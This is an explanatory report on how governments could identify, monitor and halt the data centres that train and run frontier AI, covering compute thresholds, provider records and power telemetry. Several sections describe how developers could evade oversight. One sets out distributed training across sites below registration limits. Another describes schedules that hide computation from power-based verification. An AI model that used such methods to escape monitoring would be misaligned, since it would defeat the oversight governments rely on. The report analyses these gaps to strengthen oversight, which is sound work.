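# What governments know about the data centres that train and run frontier AI, and whether they could stop them

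## How frontier AI depends on data centres

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. Finding the right weights takes an enormous amount of arithmetic, and so does using them to answer a question or write a program. Developers do this arithmetic on specialised chips, many thousands at a time, in data centres. These are industrial buildings with their own substations and cooling plant, and sometimes their own power stations.

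Developers cannot train or run frontier AI models without data centres, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Some researchers and legislators therefore think governments could use them to oversee frontier AI, and perhaps to halt it in an emergency. How far a government could do this depends on what it can find out about a site and what it could do with that information.

### Chips, clusters and facilities

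An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first developed for drawing images. The American company Nvidia dominates GPU design, while Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, the TPU and the Trainium. An advanced GPU can draw up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as an ordinary data-centre processor, according to *Data Centers and Cloud Computing*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators. That electricity turns into heat, and removing it takes more power. Their power use and heat make AI data centres stand out among the more than 5,000 data centres in the United States, many of which do routine work such as hosting websites and email.

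A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers use very fast networks to link thousands of chips to work on one job. The linked chips are called a cluster. A facility is the physical site, either one data centre or a group of buildings in one place. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks the industry, counts neighbouring buildings (as a rule of thumb, those less than 10 km apart) as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator, even if they don't share a network.

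Clusters and facilities often don't correspond one to one. One facility may hold several clusters that work for different customers, and one job may run across several clusters. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* notes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across multiple clusters. *Data Centers 2026*, from the industry newsletter Data Center Richness, reports that Google has groups of campuses around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio, where AI runs alongside ordinary cloud services.

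### From training to public use

Training is the computation that produces or improves a model, and it has two main stages. In pretraining, the model's weights are adjusted so that it gets better at predicting what comes next in a vast body of text. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the training process strengthens whatever led to good results. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) credits this second stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. Frontier training runs on large clusters, which can be almost anywhere with enough power because no customer is waiting for an answer.

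Companies usually deploy a finished model internally before releasing it to the public. Staff use it to write code, run experiments or help build its successor. This internal deployment needs no announcement and can take place on the same clusters as training. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, now publishes figures on the share of its AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its computing, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Internal deployment is not obviously safer than public release. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model inside the company may have easier access to private code, including its own weights.

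Once a model is trained, it can be run to answer requests or carry out tasks, which is called serving or, among engineers, inference. A user's question travels to a data centre, the chips there run the model, and the answer travels back. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips, but a popular service runs many copies at once and needs thousands. Location does matter for serving. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains that serving from near the users shortens delays and saves bandwidth, which is one reason companies spread these sites across the world. The same paper describes an unresolved disagreement about how AI's energy use divides between training and serving. The International Energy Agency sees a decisive shift towards serving, while a joint study by the Electric Power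 Research Institute and Epoch AI found the trend unclear.

Only the file of weights has to carry over from one stage to the next. A company can copy it from a training site to a dozen serving sites, or leave it in place and give the chips there a different task.

### Units of computation and power

An operation is one basic step of arithmetic, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Technical papers often use the term FLOP, short for floating-point operation. The counts are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10²⁶, which is a one followed by 26 zeros.

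Two measures use this unit and are easy to confuse. Operations per second measures how fast hardware computes, like speed, while a model's total training computation is the number of operations used to train it, like distance travelled.

A data centre's speed indicates only what someone *could* train there, and a slower site can do the same training by running for longer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, can perform about 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. The largest training total that Epoch AI knows of is about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, for xAI's model Grok 4. At the estimated speed, the Abilene chips would perform that many operations in just under three days. A real job would take longer, because no job keeps every chip at its theoretical peak, and because the estimate assumes 8-bit arithmetic, which is fast but too imprecise for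 some calculations.

Since chips differ, analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 2 × 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Abilene comes to about a million H100-equivalents.

The other common measure is electric power, in megawatts (MW, a million watts) or gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). A site that draws 100 MW around the clock uses as much electricity as 80,000 average American households, according to the Congressional Research Service. Published figures for the same site can differ because they measure different things. "IT power" covers only the computing hardware, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* usually multiplies it by 1.2 to 1.4 to estimate the peak power of the whole facility. Both figures are capacities, and average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity.

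### The largest sites

In late November 2026 Epoch AI ranked these five sites as the largest in the world by IT power.

| Site | Owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Meta Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
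| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle draws more power than Abilene but does less computing, so megawatts are only a rough guide to how much computing a site can do. The power figures are also estimates, based mostly on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects about four in five to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

The institute tracks 99 sites with a combined 15.7 GW of IT power. Cooling and other overheads bring the total to 20.4 GW, nearly twice the peak demand of New York City. The list still leaves out much of the world's AI computing. In September, when it covered 86 sites, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated their share at 44%.

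These numbers go out of date quickly. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. In February 2024, Sastry and colleagues described the typical AI supercomputer as using up to dozens of megawatts. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, now under construction, should reach about 2,260 megawatts in 2028.

### Owner, operator, tenant, developer

The names in the table do not show how roles are divided. The owner holds the buildings or the chips inside them, the operator runs the site day to day, the tenant rents the computing power, and the developer makes the model.

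One company can fill all four roles, but often several share them. At Abilene the infrastructure company Crusoe built the site, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them to develop and run its models. In August 2026 Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* listed three users of SpaceXAI's chips in Memphis: SpaceXAI itself, the coding company Cursor, and Anthropic, which competes with SpaceXAI. Even leading AI companies normally rent computing. Epoch AI reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic owns more than a small part of the computing it uses. This makes it harder to say who could be made to act.

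### Why computing became a point of oversight

The idea of governing AI through its hardware predates the current building boom. T. Hwang drew attention to it in 2018, and Sastry and colleagues developed it at length in 2024. They point out that data, algorithms and finished models are information, which anyone with a copy can duplicate at almost no cost. Computing power comes from physical objects, which they argue gives it four properties useful for governance.

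A large cluster of chips is detectable because it needs a big building and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, as a last resort by pulling out a cable. It is quantifiable because an inspector can count the chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is also concentrated. When the paper describing these properties was written, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it relied on machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

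Ownership of the finished chips is concentrated as well. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. But frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's total at that time, according to Epoch AI. A government that monitored every large AI site would therefore spend much of its effort on computing unrelated to frontier models.

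Sastry and colleagues saw limits and risks in governing AI through computing. They warned that reporting duties could expose private and commercial information and concentrate power, that better algorithms would let developers do more with less computing, and that some dangerous specialised models need little computing.

The point about algorithms became stronger in December 2026, when Anthropic stated that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10²⁶ operations, including reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters. The arithmetic partly supports this worry. At theoretical peak speed, Abilene would perform 10²⁶ operations in about fourteen hours. A site with a hundredth of its capacity, drawing around 8 MW, would not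 stand out by its size, yet it could do the same in just under two months, or in about half a year if its chips ran at a third of their peak speed.

Large facilities may still matter, for two reasons. First, the finding covers only "most" models, so the strongest Claude models may have used more. Second, developers also need computing for the research that precedes a final training run, for large-scale internal deployment and for serving millions of users. Brookings reports that research and serving appear to make up a growing share of developers' computing use. Still, the finding weakens any plan that depends on outsiders noticing every important training run.

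### Knowing the facility and knowing the model

Governments can also learn about frontier AI models by reading a developer's safety reports, seeing its test results, or having their own experts test a model for dangerous abilities. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, treated this kind of information separately from information about facilities. It included one requirement to report the existence, location and total computing power of large clusters, and another to hand over the results of safety tests.

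A government can have either kind of knowledge without the other. For example, Epoch AI has worked out when each building at the Abilene site opened, using satellite pictures of cooling units and parked cars, a state filing and remarks on an Oracle earnings call. Any government could do the same and still not know which model OpenAI was training there or how that model had performed in a safety test.

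The Chinese developer Z.ai publishes the weights of its GLM models, so a foreign safety institute can download one and test it for as long as it likes, but it would learn nothing about the company's computers from those tests. Outsiders learn about the computers from accounts such as *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026), which relays a report that Z.ai has finished a one-gigawatt site with only Chinese-made chips and has switched on part of it.

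A government can learn from test results what a model can do, but not where it is running, how many copies there are or whom to call if something goes wrong. For that it needs visibility of the facilities, meaning current, checkable knowledge of which ones matter, what they are doing, who controls them and whether anyone can interrupt their work. Each of these depends on the others. For example, an order to stop achieves little if it reaches a landlord who cannot tell which machines in the building are running the model.

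## Which facilities count

Most data centres aren't used for frontier AI, so a government that wants to oversee the ones that are needs a rule for identifying them. Legislators and researchers have proposed rules based on computing speed, network speed, memory or electricity use, or letting a regulator decide case by case. A facility or cluster that falls under such a rule is "covered". Every version covers some irrelevant sites and misses some relevant ones.

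### Ways of drawing the line

Computing speed, in operations per second, is the most direct measure. The US Department of Commerce used it in a proposed reporting rule, published in the Federal Register (2024) and based on President Biden's since-revoked executive order. The rule would have covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10²⁰ operations per second. A threshold this high excludes ordinary web hosting but includes hardware that could train a large model. However, nobody can tell a cluster's speed from outside the building, and the threshold misses slower clusters that run for longer.

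The Commerce proposal also had a network test, which counted machines together only if data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines. Chips working on one training job normally have to exchange results constantly, so a fast network distinguishes a cluster from a hall of unrelated computers. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill that Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced that December, kept the figure of 10²⁰, mentioned a lower network speed of 100 gigabits per second, and required the machines to be in the same place. Network tests miss training methods that work over slow connections.

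A model has to fit into the fast memory attached to the chips. Robi Rahman of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, points out that every cluster threshold so far has measured only computing power. A cluster of older chips with a lot of memory can therefore hold a large model and stay under the limit. Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) proposes covering any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of this memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Research workstations and single servers would stay below that.

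Electrical load is the easiest of these to measure, because someone has to supply the power, and it is the most common in legislation. The UK government's *Data centres* describes thresholds in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require operators to register with Ofcom, the communications regulator. Lee's *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026) reports that Singapore passed a licensing law in October. In the United States, King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* summarises a Senate bill on tax breaks and disclosure, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) covers a House bill on environmental reporting. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed construction freeze, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), is the only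 one of the five measures aimed at the dangers of AI itself.

| Law or proposal | Electrical threshold |
|---|---|
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | 1 MW of IT load, or 10 MW if the site serves only its owner |
| Singapore Digital Infrastructure Bill (passed) | 3 MW of IT load for an efficiency licence, 10 MW for a security and resilience licence |
| US Senate, Sanders bill | Over 20 MW, plus dense racks or liquid cooling |
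| US Senate, S.5054 | 25 MW |
| US House, Barragán and Beyer bill | Over 50 MW, AI data centres only |

A megawatt of IT power can run about 1,200 H100-equivalents, at the Abilene site's ratio of computing to power, or it can run the systems that keep a bank's records. About two-thirds of Singapore's 70 data centres cross the country's higher thresholds, and most of them presumably have no part in frontier AI.

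The last option is to let a regulator designate sites. When a House of Commons committee debated the UK bill in February, the MP Alison Griffiths objected that "capacity is not the same as criticality", because a large backup site may matter less than a small one that many services depend on. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that capacity was a proxy, and that regulators could partly cover smaller sites by naming them as critical suppliers, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)* (2026). The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment, tabled by Baroness Kidron in August, that would let Ofcom bring any data centre under the bill, whatever its load, if an incident there would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life. Designation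 works well for unusual cases, but the regulator must already know that the site exists.

### The American proposal in numbers

In addition to its cluster threshold, the Commerce proposal set a threshold for models of more than 10²⁶ operations in a training run.

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. This is the "dense" figure, which leaves out a shortcut that lets chips skip some zeros, and the proposal left it out too. Reaching the threshold therefore takes

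10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 chips.

At 40% utilisation, a plausible rate for a large job, such a cluster does 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

A cluster at the threshold could train a reportable model in a month. A cluster half that size would need two months and would fall outside the cluster rule. The owner of the chips would not have had to report the smaller cluster, though the developer would still have had to report the training run.

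Fewer chips are needed to reach the threshold if they are newer. Nvidia's GB200 comes in units of 72 chips, and Rahman lists each unit at 1.62 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. A cluster would therefore reach the threshold with about 44,000 chips, or some 620 units. At Abilene, about a million H100-equivalents use 824 MW. At that ratio, a threshold cluster would need around 81 MW for its computing hardware, and 97 to 113 MW including cooling and other overheads. With the less efficient chips at New Carlisle, the computing hardware alone would need about 127 MW.

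These figures depend on how many bits each number has, which the proposal didn't specify when it set a limit on "integer or floating-point operations". An H100 works twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, so if 8-bit operations count, 50,000 chips would exceed the limit, and a cluster like Abilene's would exceed it at about 41 MW. An operator with 70,000 H100s could have argued either way about whether it had to report.

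### Hard cases

Suppose three companies each rent 40,000 H100s on one campus and keep their networks separate. Together the chips exceed 10²⁰ operations per second, but no single cluster does, so the Commerce proposal would have covered none of them. The Romney bill might have counted them together, because it refers to machines in the same place. Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate would, because it counts everything on a site that one entity owns or operates, regardless of the number of occupants. That approach is better for learning about the building, though it doesn't show which tenant is training what.

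The UK thresholds are also stricter for shared sites than for private ones. According to Gowling WLG's *Regulating data centres*, the 1 MW threshold applies to sites that host multiple clients. This makes sense for a law about outages, but it means that a 2 MW site hosting small businesses' websites would be covered while an AI developer's own 9 MW site would not. The 9 MW site could hold about 11,000 H100-equivalents and complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations in under a month. The EU requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

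Developers can also join several sites for one training run, as Google and OpenAI have already done with separate clusters. Rahman cites a study by Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov of how far this could go, which gives an example of 23 large data centres linked by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable and using 10 GW of power in total. The sites would average over 400 MW each, so any threshold discussed here would cover them, but a register of individual sites would not show that they were all training the same model. The Commerce proposal might have treated them as a single cluster, but only if long-distance fibre counted as "data center networking", a phrase it did not define. The Sanders bill uses the phrase "otherwise connected sites" and doesn't define that either.

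Serving is harder to cover because it doesn't need big sites. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, but a cluster of only a few can run it. A company could serve a model from a hundred places and stay below the threshold at every one. Counting the company's whole business would make more sense. Singapore does this for cloud providers, which need a licence if they average at least 100 million Singapore dollars a year in revenue from users there. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a US House bill, also sets company-wide thresholds. Its "very large" tier begins at $5 billion in revenue plus $10 billion in certain spending, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). Company-wide tests can be used to identify who is responsible, but not where the machines are.

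The UK measure counts the power supplied to *installed* equipment, so a site under construction counts as zero while it is an empty shell, however large its substation. A big campus would cross 1 MW almost as soon as its racks went in, but by then the project would be well advanced, and the figure would not indicate the site's final size. The Commerce proposal required quarterly notice of clusters planned for the next six months. The Sanders bill would cover a site by its maximum rated capacity and by what its racks or cooling are "designed" to do, which an official can read from the plans. Design capacity is the better test for a government that wants time to prepare.

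### Training spread over many small sites

All these rules are based on the assumption that frontier training needs large clusters, but that assumption is weakening. Researchers have developed methods in which separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model and combine their results only occasionally, so ordinary internet connections are good enough. A developer who wanted to avoid oversight could in principle split a run among sites too small to appear on any register.

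Rahman used a simulator fitted to published experiments to estimate how far a developer could get by splitting training across small sites. The simulation starts from a draft international agreement by Aaron Scher and colleagues (2025), which would require registration of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. That limit is about 1/6,300 of the Commerce threshold and the strictest in the literature. The simulated developer keeps every site below the 16-H100 limit and uses consumer-grade internet, while the authorities actively search for signs of illicit training.

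In other ways the scenario favours the developer, who has all the good training data needed, loses no time to broken machines and can train for two years. The time limit exists because a long run stops being worthwhile once someone could start later, with better chips and methods, and finish with a better model. Rahman puts that limit at about four and a half months at today's pace of progress. It reaches two years only if the agreement has already slowed progress.

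The simulator gives the cheapest arrangement that reaches each legal threshold in that time.

| Training total | Rule with that threshold | Sites | Hardware cost | Ordinary run of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Scher and colleagues' draft agreement | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

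The training totals already allow for the work wasted when copies of a model train separately, drift apart and are then combined. In the last row, the chips would have to perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations to do the work of 10²⁶ in one place. The last column also accounts for model size. Small sites have room only for small models, which gain less and less from further training, so a well-designed run in one place could match the model in the last row with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations.

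This is a serious problem for strict thresholds. A great many organisations could afford two sites and $1.6 million, so a ban at 10²⁴ operations could not rely on a register of clusters alone. The problem is much smaller at 10²⁶, where the developer would need about 75,000 chips in more than 4,700 places for two years. In one cluster, the same chips could do 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days, at 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation. Rahman concludes that distributed training could yield models "as capable as current frontier models", but the table doesn't quite support this. Its best result is equivalent to a run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about a twenty-fourth of the estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models needed no more than 10²⁶ operations, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

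There is also less evidence for larger training runs. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The simulator's efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model, and Rahman extends them to up to 250 times that number. Rahman acknowledges substantial uncertainty beyond 10²⁶ operations but holds that the thresholds themselves can be crossed. That seems fair, particularly since Covenant-72B did better than several of the simulator's original assumptions.

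Companies also have little motive to evade SB 53, which mostly requires transparency and carries penalties of up to $1 million. Distributed training costs about three times as much as ordinary training at the 10²⁵ level, and no sensible company would spend billions on hidden sites to avoid those requirements. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive today but worries about a future in which the law forbids the training outright.

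Rahman's main recommended change to the thresholds is to apply the memory limit alongside the computing limit, so that a cluster exceeding either one falls under the rule. In the simulation, this cuts the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion to about 91 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). The developer then needs about five times as many sites for the same quality, and a run of 10²⁵ operations costs roughly 50% more. Evasion becomes more expensive but remains possible. The extra sites also give governments more chances to detect it by other means, and Rahman recommends several: a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and ordinary intelligence work. Rahman rejects limits on internet speed as too great a burden on everyone else, and monitoring of internet traffic as too easy to defeat. None of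 the recommended measures rates higher than "medium" against a state determined to hide its work.

Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers lowering the size above which clusters must be monitored. This would work for a while, but each reduction subjects more universities and small firms to monitoring and makes the tracking more intrusive.

### Do efficiency gains make thresholds obsolete?

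A threshold would become outdated even if nobody tried to evade it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less computation, and Barnett reports estimates of the yearly reduction that range from threefold to sixtyfold. At the low end, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. The cluster needed would shrink from the 100,000 chips and 81 MW in the earlier calculation to about 11,000 chips and 9 MW. At the high end, fewer than 2,000 chips would be enough after one year.

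The researcher Sara Hooker has argued on these grounds that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) takes up her argument and lists further gaps. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question, use little computation to train a new model on an existing one's outputs, or adapt an existing model with typically less than 1% of the computation used to train it. Shifting the focus from training models to running them wouldn't solve the problem, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), because the computation needed to run a highly capable model also falls.

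A fixed threshold for facilities also comes to cover too many sites over time. In 2024 the Commerce Department expected its proposal to affect between zero and 15 companies. The 99 sites that Epoch AI now tracks average about 159 MW of IT power, roughly twice what a cluster at the threshold needs with chips like Abilene's. The threshold once applied to only a few exceptional clusters, but a fairly ordinary large AI site now meets it. Meanwhile, smaller sites are becoming able to do what only those exceptional clusters could do before.

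Most of the proposals allow the threshold to be updated in some form, but they disagree on which way it should move, and a schedule for updates can't settle that. The Federal Register notice suggests that updates might limit how many additional companies have to report, which means raising the threshold as hardware improves. That suits someone who wants to watch the few leading developers. Barnett wants to lower it as algorithms improve, so that it keeps covering models of the same ability, which suits someone who wants to prevent a particular dangerous ability.

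Thresholds may also be updated too slowly. The Romney bill in the U.S. Senate would have had the Secretary of Commerce recommend changes to the definition of a covered model at least every two years, but not to the figure for data centres. By even the slowest estimate of progress, the computing needed would fall ninefold in that time, and Congress would still have had to act on the recommendations. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a system modelled on Basel III, the international rules on bank capital, in which requirements would tighten when AI abilities were advancing quickly and relax when they were not. A moving threshold would also make it harder for companies to plan their releases to stay just under it, a practice familiar to bank regulators.

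Another reply is to combine several measures, as Rahman's either-or rule for computing and memory does. The Sanders bill is more elaborate. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", and any site above 20 MW that either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or cools its hardware with liquid. The 72 chips in a GB200 unit can draw about 70 kilowatts by themselves, so modern AI hardware easily passes the rack test, while many older data centres would not. Adding these physical tests is a sensible way to make an electricity threshold more selective, but they apply only above 20 MW. A smaller site is covered only if someone can show that it develops or runs AI models at scale.

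Combining criteria can also narrow a rule. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* defines a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, and its higher tiers add criteria for both revenue and spending. A company that trained a very capable model cheaply, the kind the efficiency objection is about, could stay out of those tiers.

Designation doesn't depend on a numerical threshold, so better algorithms can't make it obsolete. But under Baroness Kidron's amendment, Ofcom would look particularly at a data centre's customers and its links to essential services. A site where a developer trains models or uses them internally might have no outside customers, and would look unimportant by that standard. To cover frontier AI, the grounds for designation would have to include the models on the site and what they can do.

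The most practical arrangement is probably to require basic registration for sites whose design electrical capacity exceeds a low threshold, and to place heavier duties on sites that a regulator selects by their hardware and use. A low threshold leaves room for efficiency gains, and registering takes operators little effort if it means filling in a short form. This arrangement would not work forever. Barnett notes that governing AI through computing would probably become infeasible if progress continues until a single consumer GPU can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Long before then, a government would need to know what the computers on a site are doing as well as how many there are.

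## Telling training from serving

An authority that has found a large AI site still doesn't know what the site is for. The same chips can train a model, serve it to the public or run experiments, and the building looks the same throughout. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, had a single Nvidia H200 chip switch from serving to training for 5 to 240 seconds at a time. A whole cluster takes longer to switch, because the operator has to load a different model and different software onto every machine, but this probably takes only hours.

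Contracts can restrict switching between serving and training more than the hardware does. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that when a cloud company serves a developer's model, the developer may not control the chips and so can't move them to research. If the developer does control them, a register entry that lists a site as "for serving" could be wrong by the next day, because the developer could have moved the chips to other work.

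### What a provider can infer from its own records

Cloud companies keep detailed records of the computing they rent out, mainly for billing and maintenance. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that these records can reveal what type of work a customer is doing and how much computation it takes, without anyone reading the customer's code or data.

Suppose a customer rents 40,000 H100s for 90 days. The bill alone sets a ceiling on the computation. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, in 16-bit arithmetic, the ceiling is

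40,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

Heim and colleagues assume 34% utilisation for a large training run. At that rate, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the threshold in California's SB 53. The provider therefore knows that the customer could have trained a model above the threshold, but the customer could instead have done several smaller runs or served a finished model. The customer's bill is still a useful filter, because very few customers rent this much.

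Network traffic helps distinguish training from serving. Chips in a training run exchange results with each other in regular patterns, while the cluster exchanges little with the internet. A public serving cluster receives requests from outside and sends answers back. Providers already meter the data going in and out of a cluster, and they know which machines are connected well enough to work on the same job.

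Power use is another clue. In a large training run, the chips compute and then exchange results in unison about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a rhythm. Serving has no such rhythm because requests keep joining and leaving the batch the chips are working on (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026).

Heim and colleagues suggest combining these clues with a declaration from the customer of what the chips are for. Software would compare the declaration with the records, and staff would look into unclear cases. The researchers interviewed six providers and learned that companies often already collect this technical data to improve their services.

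The records don't show which model is running, what data went into it or whether it passed a safety test. To find out, a provider would have to look at the customer's code or data, which Heim and colleagues consider unacceptable. They describe an alternative called confidential computing, in which a secure part of the chip certifies particular facts about a job and keeps the rest secret. This technology isn't yet ready for that purpose.

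### What later tests found

The early evidence on accuracy was limited. Heim and colleagues cited a classifier that told AI jobs apart with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but this is a different task from telling training from serving. The researchers who built such classifiers had mostly run the example jobs themselves, on a small range of hardware.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested whether a classifier could tell training from other work using nine readings that Nvidia chips report about themselves, such as power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The classifier was 98.2% accurate across 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU. Training is hard to hide partly because it involves an extra step of computation. After processing a piece of text (the forward pass), a model being trained works backwards through the calculation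 to find out how its weights should change. This backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training needs about three times as much as serving for the same amount of text.

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a classifier that scored 97% at distinguishing training, serving and non-AI work, using readings from a current probe clamped around the power cables of one H200 chip. It was tested on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power when the chip updated the weights.

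These results support the first half of the 2024 claim, that records can reveal the type of work, though the experiments used one to eight chips. The evidence for whole facilities comes from simulation, because real measurements are proprietary. Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter on a site's supply and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows.

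The amount of computation is harder to establish from power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, point out that the energy an operation uses depends on the number format, the values involved and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can therefore do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work. On Nvidia A100 chips, they found a schedule that hid computation worth 41% of the machine's declared capacity. Their worst-case bound was 116%, which exceeds 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. Under the tightest restrictions they considered, including letting the inspector rerun the declared work, the bound fell to about 6%.

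The estimate from billing records is still valid, because a tenant can't do more computation than the rented chips allow, whatever the power meter reads. But if the authority suspects the company that owns the chips, it can't rely on that company's bills, and power readings alone can't replace them.

### What an authority would want to know

For training, an authority would mainly want to know when a run starts, how large it is and which developer is behind it. Knowing when a run starts gives the authority time to ask about safety before the model exists. Provider records are well suited to answering all three questions, although a know-your-customer check may be needed to confirm who is behind an account. Few customers train at this scale, and a run lasts weeks or months, so the answers don't change quickly.

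Serving raises more questions, and the answers can change by the hour. The authority would want to know which model is running, how many copies there are, who uses them and where else the model runs. If one copy needs 32 chips, the 40,000 chips in the earlier example could run 1,250 copies, each handling many requests at once. A different model might need twice as many chips per copy, so the provider can't calculate the number of copies without knowing the model. The users are often customers of the developer, and the company renting out the chips may know nothing about them. Each provider's records also cover only its own chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, stress that effective monitoring has to include every copy. They suggest using strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and watching that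 data centre closely.

*Beyond Training*, published in September 2026 by the computer scientist Samar Ansari, rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling models in use.

| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Available now | 15 | Counting the text each customer processes, identifying account holders, recording the region that handles a request, limiting use, suspending access |
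| About 2 to 3 years away | 2 | Logging which parts of a model each request activates, certifying in secure hardware what software ran |
| About 5 to 10 years away | 2 | Mathematical proof that a particular model produced an answer, a hardware certificate for each answer |
| Speculative | 1 | Measuring the energy used by each request as a form of oversight |

"Available now" means that a major company already uses the underlying technology in a product, not that a regulator could trust the results. Companies already count usage and identify accounts for billing, but reliable proof of *which* model is running is mostly in the later rows.

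Ansari also assesses whom each mechanism would work against. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state-level organisation that runs the models itself, and only three help even partly. The readiness ratings are largely one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The broad pattern is believable because most of the mechanisms depend on the organisation running the model to operate them honestly.

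### Where the computing goes

According to *Beyond Training*, the training thresholds in the EU AI Act and the revoked American executive order impose no duties based on computation used for serving. They also concern only a small part of what developers do with their chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on computing for research and development in 2024. The figures for two smaller Chinese developers were 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went on experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

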